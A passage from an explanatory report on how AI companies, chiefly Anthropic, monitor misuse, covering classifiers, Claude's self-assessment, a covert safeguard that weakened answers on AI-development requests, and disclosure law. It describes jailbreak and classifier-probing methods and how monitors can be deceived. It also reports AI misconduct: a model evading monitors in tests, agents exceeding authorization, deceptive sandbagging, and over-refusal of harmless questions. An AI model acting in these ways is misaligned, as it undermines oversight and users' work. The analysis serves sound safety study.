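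The most practical difference is that other organizations use the image classifier, while OpenAI runs its biology monitor itself. Those organizations have to choose thresholds and hire reviewers, and they can't do either well without knowing how often the classifier is wrong. Customers don't need that information about the biology monitor because they don't operate it.

The image classifier was also easier to test on real cases. NCMEC holds material from past investigations, but nobody has a similar archive of people using chatbots to build biological weapons. OpenAI has relied heavily on experts who play attackers, and their success rate depends on their skill and how long they try.

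Security also explains part of the difference. A detailed description of what the biology monitor looks for could help an attacker, as Google's threat models could. An attacker can also reword a question many times and learn from each reply. The image classifier is harder to probe this way because organizations get access only if they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and anyone who tested ChatGPT's defenses by uploading abusive images would be giving OpenAI evidence of a crime.

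But this doesn't justify withholding every figure. OpenAI published the image classifier's card, which reveals weaknesses that an offender could exploit, including lower detection for some groups of children, because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. It made a similar judgment in 2025 when it disclosed that its biology monitor had missed 16% of the dangerous content in a test.

OpenAI may also be more harmed by a bad result for its biology or cybersecurity monitors than by one for its image classifier. It justifies releasing its most capable models partly by pointing to those monitors, so a low detection rate could raise doubts about whether a model should be on sale. No model's release depends on the image classifier in the same way. There is no evidence that this has influenced what OpenAI publishes, but it is a reason for outsiders to want the figures.

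Some of them would be fairly safe to release because they wouldn't help someone write a better jailbreak. For example, OpenAI could publish the share of live biology flags that its reviewers confirm, as fal did for abuse images, or how often the monitor interrupts working virologists.

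## Anthropic: classifiers, self-assessment and customer-held data

Anthropic builds many of the monitors for Claude from Claude itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) described classifiers that are Claude models, each instructed or specially trained to detect one kind of violation. Several can run on the same conversation at once.

If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the answer in a safer direction. Anthropic blocks answers entirely only in a narrow set of cases. The blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons have the longest public record.

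### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic calls its method for building these blocking classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to flag and what to allow. They use it to produce training examples, then train the classifier on them. If the rules change, Anthropic has to retrain the classifier.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if Claude's answer covered enough of a list of topics that a useful answer would include. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks to 4.4%. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system, and they found one universal jailbreak.

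The first version required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, although that increase was not statistically significant.

It also could miss attacks because it examined Claude's answers without the conversation that led to them. An attacker could tell Claude to refer to each dangerous chemical as a baking ingredient, and the answer would look like a cake recipe. The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses an "exchange classifier" that examines the answer together with the conversation, including any instruction to use code words.

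Running an exchange classifier on every exchange would have taken too much compute, so the researchers put an activation probe in front of it. According to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU), the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This helps because the two detectors pick up different signals, so one can make up for some of the other's mistakes. In Google's experimental cascade, by contrast, Gemini alone decided the uncertain cases.

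| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How it checks an answer | By itself | Together with the conversation |
| Added computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on ordinary users | 0.38 percentage points more refusals of harmless questions | Refuses 0.05% of production traffic |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the successor uses a fortieth as much computation as running the exchange classifier on all traffic. Anthropic says the successor adds about 1% to computation, so the exchange classifier alone would have added roughly 40%, more than the system it was meant to replace.

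The first refusal figure is an increase in mistaken refusals. The second covers all refusals by the new system in real use, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on how often the system refuses by mistake. In a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier illustration, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

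The researchers also had people attack the new system for more than 1,700 hours and reported strong protection. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, said that Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for its contractors for eleven months. The contractors had 133 million exchanges with Claude in that time.

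### Claude Fable 5 and the question about protein

Anthropic set its filters to catch a much wider range of requests for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5 is based on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at hacking. Flagged requests about biology, cybersecurity or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) visibly fall back to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Within days of the launch, Anthropic also replaced a hidden limit on requests about AI development with a visible fallback.

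The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic said fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The figure covers all fallbacks, not just those that follow a greeting. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported a fallback at the start of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". A greeting contains no biology, so the classifier may have reacted to text that the software adds automatically, or it may have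 made a mistake.

Famulare's experience shows why an average fallback rate can mislead. If most fallbacks happen to people who work in biology, those people can barely use the model and a tax accountant may never see a fallback, even though a 5% rate spread evenly across users would be a minor annoyance.

The 5% is also up to a hundred times the 0.05% in the table. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many exchanges, but most of the difference probably comes from how much the classifiers are meant to catch. Earlier classifiers were meant to catch requests for help with weapons, whereas Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. A low false positive rate for one rule is therefore of little use in predicting the rate for the next.

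Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 before it had a more precise biology classifier. The company wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that such a person could disguise the work as ordinary research. Some real research also looks alarming. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

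The fallback makes this choice easier to defend, because a user whose harmless question triggers it still gets an answer. For "What is protein?", the weaker model's answer is probably just as good. Users lose the most on difficult scientific work, where they have the most reason to want the stronger model.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People should now get answers from Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks.

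Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It also kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. A doctor's question about treating a poisoned patient could be blocked or allowed, because it is both clinical and toxicological. Anthropic has since opened a verification program that gives life scientists access to some Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards.

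The 85% figure measures only the drop in how often the classifier interrupts people. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful requests and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate for either version. The drop could mean that the classifier became much more precise, that it now misses more of such content, or both.

Outsiders can measure the false positive rate by sending Fable 5 harmless exam questions and counting the fallbacks. An anonymous tester did this in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. The tester warned that the results describe the classifier only at the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune it on its servers without changing the model. Outsiders can't safely measure the detection rate this way, since they would have to send requests for help with weapons.

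### Claude assesses its own conversations

A visible fallback also informs attackers. They learn at once that a classifier has fired, and can reword the request until it stops. In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that gives them no such signal. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explained how Claude reviews its own conversations, which it had been doing since June:

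1. The user sends a message, and Claude answers as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation".
3. Claude returns a compact assessment. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, why Claude reached this view.
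4. The system stores the assessment. The user doesn't see it, and it does not become part of the conversation that Claude reads next.
5. Every night, the system groups the flags by organization. If an account has collected several high-priority flags in a day, its case goes to Anthropic's safety staff.

The last two steps come from a longer account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), whose headline presents the system as secret, round-the-clock surveillance of users.

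Self-assessment takes little extra computation, for much the same reason as an activation probe. While Claude writes an answer, it temporarily stores the results of its calculations on the conversation so far in the KV cache. To assess the conversation, it then has to read only the new instruction and write a few words. According to 凤凰网, this adds less than 2% to the computation.

Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Training at this stage adjusted Claude based only on the assessments, not the user's messages or Claude's answers, so that Claude would not learn to produce harmful content from the examples. In the second stage, Claude practiced and was scored on six things: a valid format, the decision to flag, the category, the subcategory, whether it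 correctly recorded a refusal, and how close its priority score was to the stronger model's.

### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they would be true detection rates only if that classifier were always right.

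For example, suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 80 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 80, it catches about 62. It may also catch some of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, but the test would presumably count those as false positives. The score could therefore overstate or understate how well self-assessment works.

Claude learned to assess conversations by imitating a stronger model, so it probably misses some of the same misuse. If Anthropic used that model, or a similar one, as the judge in its test, the test would not detect the errors they share. Human experts could check a random sample of conversations, including ones that no classifier had flagged, but misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

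A false positive rate of 1% is also high for a system that checks every conversation. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. The priority score and the nightly grouping matter because Anthropic's staff could not read all the other flagged conversations. A business with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, so ranking customers by their number of flags would mostly pick out the largest ones.

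Other results suggest that Claude does more than memorize the categories it was taught. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still detected these kinds of misuse almost as well as before. Larger models did much better. Of the four sizes compared, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of conversations.

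Self-assessment has also caught things that Anthropic's other tools missed. In one investigation, Anthropic used it to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, and passed the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate "pig-butchering" scams, in which criminals win a victim's trust, often by feigning romance, then persuade them to invest in a fraud. These cases are better evidence of its usefulness than the 78%, because they don't depend on another classifier's judgments. The first case also shows how much the earlier monitors had missed.

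### Can a deceived model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method is circular. If an attacker has persuaded Claude to help, the same model must then recognize the deception. A small, separate classifier is less able to interpret a conversation, but it isn't exposed to the persuasion in the same way. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

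The objection is reasonable, although being asked to assess a conversation is a different task from taking part in it. A model that has accepted a story about a chemistry teacher might still recognize, when asked directly, that the teacher wanted a nerve agent. To settle this, Anthropic would need to report separate results for conversations in which Claude refused and those in which a jailbreak worked. Refused requests are presumably easier to flag, so a combined figure could hide a weak result on successful jailbreaks.

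When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, it reduced the success rate of attackers who adapt only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic therefore uses it for later review instead.

Self-assessment can also record Claude's own misconduct, and it has detected agents taking actions their users had not authorized. But O'Shei's worry is most serious for this kind of misconduct, because a model that deliberately deceived its user could also deceive the assessment, whereas a jailbroken model usually has no reason to hide anything.

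Anthropic can avoid flagging legitimate security research by adding a note to the assessment instruction that a researcher has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source program. Claude then does not flag work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. This is more precise than exempting the researcher's whole account.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic has to store data to group flags over time, but many businesses don't want it to store theirs. With Fable 5, Anthropic started keeping data for 30 days, even for business customers, to connect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an attack on about 50 organizations, in which an AI agent handed parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the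 next.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, partly because rules limit who may see their data. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta in November. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of a stolen password. They also look for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic does not explain how the systems connect separate requests. In 2025 it described one technique for this, hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then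 looks for patterns across the summaries.

When the system finds a pattern, it creates an alert for the customer, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This is unrelated to the safety cases in which companies argue that a model is safe to release. The alert contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security staff have to look up the conversations in their own storage. No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

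This would help the hospital in the earlier examples a good deal because Anthropic's system leaves a stored record, unlike Microsoft's exemption from human review. The hospital's own staff, who may already have permission to see patients' data, can open the conversation and clear the nurse who asked about self-harm. The hospital pays its cloud provider for the storage, and Anthropic charges nothing extra.

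The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim of the misuse, such as when a thief uses its password, and less well when the customer, or the employee who receives the alerts, is responsible. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) does not explain what the company would do if a customer ignored an alert. An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' accounts might also be harder to spot, because each company's data is stored separately.

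Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their approval doesn't represent the whole market. They are good judges of whether the system protects their data, but their approval doesn't show whether it catches misuse. Anthropic's announcement includes no detection rate or false positive rate.

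### A stolen key in the September threat report

Anthropic also publishes reports on misuse it has found. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a case that shows why stolen passwords worry Anthropic's customers.

The attackers were probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. During their break-ins, the attackers also stole API keys, which let software use an AI model on a customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, continued an attack on a nonprofit, and worked on an online shop for stolen payment card details whose web address imitated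 that of the French national police.

Anthropic could reconstruct what the attackers built, whom they targeted and which aliases they used, but it doesn't explain in its account of the stolen key how it discovered them or why that took three weeks. Anthropic lists several ways it learns of misuse on its *Threat Intelligence* page, including its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, partner organizations and public sources. A reader can't tell whether a classifier flagged the attackers or someone reported them. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of their requests Claude refused, which would help show whether the safeguards slowed them down.

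Three weeks is a long time in a case like this. Anthropic argued for reviewing conversations afterward on the assumption that a biological weapon takes weeks or months to build, but the same group of hackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a nightly review would have come too late for that victim, although it could have protected the next one.

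The report can't show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. In a larger published analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It then extended its probes to look for the riskiest behavior it had found. This count also leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch.

The same problem affects the report's most reassuring finding. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harm. That may well be right, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three of the nine months covered, and criminals who could get what they needed from Opus or Sonnet had little reason to try to get past stricter filters.

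## Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development requests

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that users couldn't see, in addition to the visible fallbacks to a weaker model that frustrated people. Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard within two days, after researchers read about it in the system card.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June 9 launch post, listed only the visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It said of these fallbacks, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

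The same day, Anthropic published a 319-page system card. Section 1.5, on page 13, described a fourth safeguard, which would "not be visible to the user". It was for requests about "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. The card's three examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first stage of a model's training), infrastructure for training a model on many machines at once, and the design of machine learning chips.

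The promise in the launch post was literally true, because it referred to the three areas on the list. But someone who read only the post could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic always told users when it limited Fable.

### How Anthropic weakened the answers

Anthropic has since rewritten section 1.5, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a critical post from the day after the launch, reproduces the original. Fable still answered flagged requests itself, but Anthropic limited its effectiveness through "methods such as" these:

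- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads. The system could, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer basic.
- **Steering vectors** change the model's activations, which a probe only reads. If a token's activation is x, the system replaces it with x + αs, where s is a list of numbers associated with some behavior and α sets how strongly to push the model toward it.
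- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of extra or altered weights, which the system could switch on only for flagged requests.

The words "such as" leave it unclear which of these Anthropic used, and Anthropic did not quantify in section 1.5 how much worse the answers became. It wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that Claude's behavior would otherwise barely change.

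Critics called this sabotage. Nothing in section 1.5 suggests that Claude would insert errors on purpose, but a weakened model probably makes more mistakes, and a user can't tell a deliberate bug from an accidental one.

In the revised card, Anthropic describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made the model's answers less useful and also caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase those signs of distress.

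Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 of every million requests, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The risk was much higher for some people. If 1% of all requests were about machine learning research, and all the flags fell on those, each of those requests would have a 3% chance of getting a weakened answer. Anthropic did not say how many of the flags it expected to be mistakes.

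### The reversal

Jonathon Ready highlighted the passage in a blog post, and Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, linked to it early on June 10. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) found that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested it would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

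Anthropic backed down late that evening, according to Understanding AI. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards take time because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic now called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. A spokesperson told Goldman that users could see more false positives after the change while the company refined its classifiers.

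Anthropic now sends flagged requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model, currently Opus 5, and shows users a notice. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Otherwise their software receives a refusal. Anthropic lists "frontier_llm" among the possible reasons for a refusal.

### Slowing down less careful developers

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could help other developers build AI systems as risky as Anthropic's without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to ignore the ban. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries. Contract terms and account bans do little to stop such adversaries.

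This is a reason to limit the help but not to hide the limit. The revised card gives the same reason for the visible fallback.

The concern is plausible but hard to assess. Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe the risk was, and in the same card it judged the model to be well below its own engineers at AI research. These positions are compatible, because a model can speed up engineers' work without being able to replace them. However, Anthropic gave no estimate of how much Fable would speed up a rival.

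Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that the policy was backwards. If the company with the best model wants to slow AI development, he wrote, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that Anthropic was doing the opposite, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than its rivals', but it would be assessing its own safeguards.

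### Does silence make a safeguard harder to beat?

The stronger argument for a silent safeguard is that attackers can use a visible fallback to refine their prompts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, an automated method from the UK AI Security Institute that improves its prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. Such a method gets no clear signal if the model just returns slightly worse code.

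Whether a safeguard is visible also affects harmless users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin in its classifiers also helps against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. If attackers can't see the boundary, the margin can presumably be smaller and block fewer harmless requests.

How much protection silence adds depends on how much the safeguard weakens the model. Suppose Fable normally succeeds at 60% of attempts at a certain training task, and an attacker wants to know whether a new wording has escaped the safeguard. To detect a difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, the attacker needs about this many runs:

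n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the normal success rate and p₂ is the weakened one. The table is based on runs with a 2,000-token prompt and a 20,000-token answer, at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the flag is visible, the attacker pays only for the prompt.

| Safeguard | Runs per wording | Cost of testing 1,000 wordings |
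|---|---|---|
| Visible flag | 1 | About $20 |
| Hidden, success falls from 60% to 50% | 384 | About $392,000 |
| Hidden, success falls from 60% to 20% | 20 | About $20,000 |

Hiding the safeguard therefore adds enormously to the cost of probing when the model gets only slightly worse. It adds much less when the model gets a lot worse, because a safeguard that withholds more help is easier to notice. A well-funded AI company could afford the probing in both cases.

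The attacker would also need to know how well an unweakened Fable does at the task. One commenter on the post expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours, while another doubted that they could do so without ever having seen the model at full strength. Anthropic had described the safeguard in the card, so developers already knew to look for a pattern.

Charging for blocked requests can also make probing harder. Anthropic (2026) now does this for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including those about frontier development, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". If it charges only for the prompt, the 1,000 attempts in the table would still cost just $20, so this probably works best against attacks that use very long prompts or huge numbers of them. Some users will also be charged for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake.

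### Why not biology or cybersecurity?

The argument about probing applies at least as strongly to biological weapons and cyberattacks, where Anthropic expects determined attackers. Yet the company made those safeguards visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this confusing. It suggests that Fable could instead pretend to search a program for security flaws and report only trivial ones.

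Weakening answers without telling the user would be more dangerous in cybersecurity or medicine than in AI development, where slow training code mostly wastes time and money. A hospital's security team might ask Fable to check the software that controls its infusion pumps, get a falsely reassuring report, and leave a serious flaw in place. A quietly weakened answer about a drug interaction could mislead a doctor.

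The harms Anthropic wants to prevent also differ. A single working exploit can do a lot of damage, so a cybersecurity safeguard has to withhold the dangerous capability almost completely, and such a large drop in performance is hard to hide. AI development speeds up gradually, so slightly worse answers can still serve Anthropic's purpose.

Anthropic's own explanation was about speed and mentioned neither of these reasons. This suggests that it simply had better classifiers ready for biology and cybersecurity. It had blocked requests about biological weapons for more than a year, and in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

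Anthropic could also have detected these requests silently and left the answers unchanged. Claude's self-assessment does this for other kinds of misuse, so a mistaken flag does not harm an innocent user's work. But with this approach, developers would have received the help before anyone could act, and closing an account does little to stop a developer who can open another.

### Mistakes that nobody can report

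People complained about Fable's visible fallbacks immediately, and Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier two months later. Users don't know to complain about a hidden safeguard. After the reversal, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answer was so good that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

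Anthropic could still have found some errors itself by reading a sample of the flagged requests, since it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But its staff would not have had the user's explanation of what the work was for, and there would have been no public pressure to fix the errors.

The extra false positives that Anthropic warned about may not have lasted. By September, it said that its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier development. It gave no figures and only compared its classifiers with one another, but the comparison suggests that a visible safeguard in this area need not be crude.

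Mowshowitz thinks the hidden safeguard would have been a bad tradeoff even if it made very few mistakes. He argues, using illustrative numbers, that a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests does less harm than a hidden limit on 0.03% if the hidden one makes people worry about 3% of requests. Some researchers did have this worry. One critic of the safeguard had talked to many friends in AI safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger it. These friends were very reluctant to use Fable at all.

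### Growing scope and unreliable experiments

A company can widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders knowing. Users might notice that the model had become worse at some task, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the safeguard, an ordinary update or chance. Outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's figure of 0.03%.

Outsiders can count how often a visible safeguard blocks a request. Evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records refusals by Fable's classifiers and, where available, the category that triggered each one. Testers can then exclude those answers or report them separately. A hidden safeguard produces an ordinary-looking answer, so the software has no refusal to record.

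The effect on most experiments would have been small. Suppose 3% of a researcher's requests get weakened answers, which fail 40% of the time, while normal answers fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate rises only from 20% to 20.6%, and about 6% of the failed answers are weakened. But a test consisting only of pretraining tasks might get weakened answers throughout, and its results would be a poor measure of what Fable can do.

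The problem is worst for research on whether models undermine their users' work. In its system card, Anthropic considers the risk of a misaligned Claude undermining research at other AI companies. A researcher who tested Fable for this and found suspiciously poor work could not have known whether the model's own goals or Anthropic's safeguard caused it.

### Hindering rivals

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that the measure seemed much more about protecting Anthropic's competitive position than about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the measure strengthened the case that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behavior.

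The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic was motivated by safety or competition. Section 1.5 mentioned no exemption for rivals with good safeguards, although the stated concern was about developers without them. But the limit covered far less than the terms of service forbid, and a startup that used Claude to build a small competing model would probably not have triggered it. Mowshowitz suspects both motives played a part, and thinks a company may legitimately stop customers from using its product to build a competing one.

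A visible limit also hinders rivals, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. But a rival who sees a refusal can immediately switch to another company's model. One who isn't told that an answer has been weakened may spend weeks building on it, and would presumably have paid the full price for Fable.

### Disclosed in the card, hidden in use

Anthropic disclosed the policy but hid each use of it, so the limit differs from both a visible fallback and a limit that a company never mentions.

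| | Has the company disclosed it? | Does the user know when it acts? | Does it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5's original limit on AI development | Yes, in the system card | No | Yes |
| Claude's self-assessment | Yes, since October 2026 | No | No |
| An undisclosed limit | No | No | Yes |

People could object to the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and their objections led the company to change it. But this depended on someone reading page 13 of a very long document. Individual users who knew that Anthropic weakened some answers still couldn't tell whether it had weakened theirs.

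Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind, though Anthropic or another company may have used one earlier. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. But training affects everyone who asks the same question, while a company can apply a hidden limit to particular customers and remove it the next day.

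The research group Forethought is more worried about limits that companies never disclose. Its *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on a sensitive subject or make it favor one government, and could aim them at a single political party or person. Governments could also press companies to do this.

Forethought also thinks Anthropic's safeguard plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution tells Claude to help as well as it can or to be clear about where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. The user would have received a misleading answer even if, as Anthropic could argue, Claude itself had not chosen to deceive anyone.

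Forethought wants companies to apply such standards to the whole system, including the software around the model. It also wants them to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers, and to disclose any others prominently. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a company kept that pledge, so for now it would depend on employees willing to report a breach.

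## What the law requires companies to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to publish how they manage severe risks, and a European code of practice has much the same provision. None of the state laws requires companies to disclose how often a filter or monitor is wrong. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report severe safety problems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law lacks this protection.

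### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA research database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish two things.

Companies must disclose a safety framework that describes how they "approach" ten subjects, including applying safeguards, judging before a release whether the safeguards are adequate, and using outsiders to assess how well they work. For each new or substantially modified model, they must also disclose a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

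A company could probably comply by writing that it uses classifiers and reviews their adequacy before each release. It would not have to explain what the classifiers look for, whether they check prompts or answers, or how many attacks they miss. The transparency report must also list generally applicable restrictions on a model's use. It is unclear whether this would cover a limit like the one on AI development in Fable 5, which weakened the answers to requests instead of blocking them.

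The framework and the risk assessments concern only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These requirements therefore don't cover Microsoft's self-harm filter or OpenAI's image classifier. They also don't cover a case like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and may not cover a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step.

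The duties apply to the company that trained a model, not to one that hosts it. SB 53 therefore does not appear to require Microsoft to report on the filters it runs around OpenAI's models on Azure.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. The public doesn't receive these summaries. Developers have no such duty for the models they sell, so state officials may know no more about a public chatbot's filters than its users do.

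Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident require actual harm, so a jailbreak that gets past every classifier doesn't count unless it leads to harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count, so OpenAI would not have had to report that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary each year.

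### Redacting a figure or never writing it down

Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted original for five years. New York and Illinois copied these rules almost word for word.

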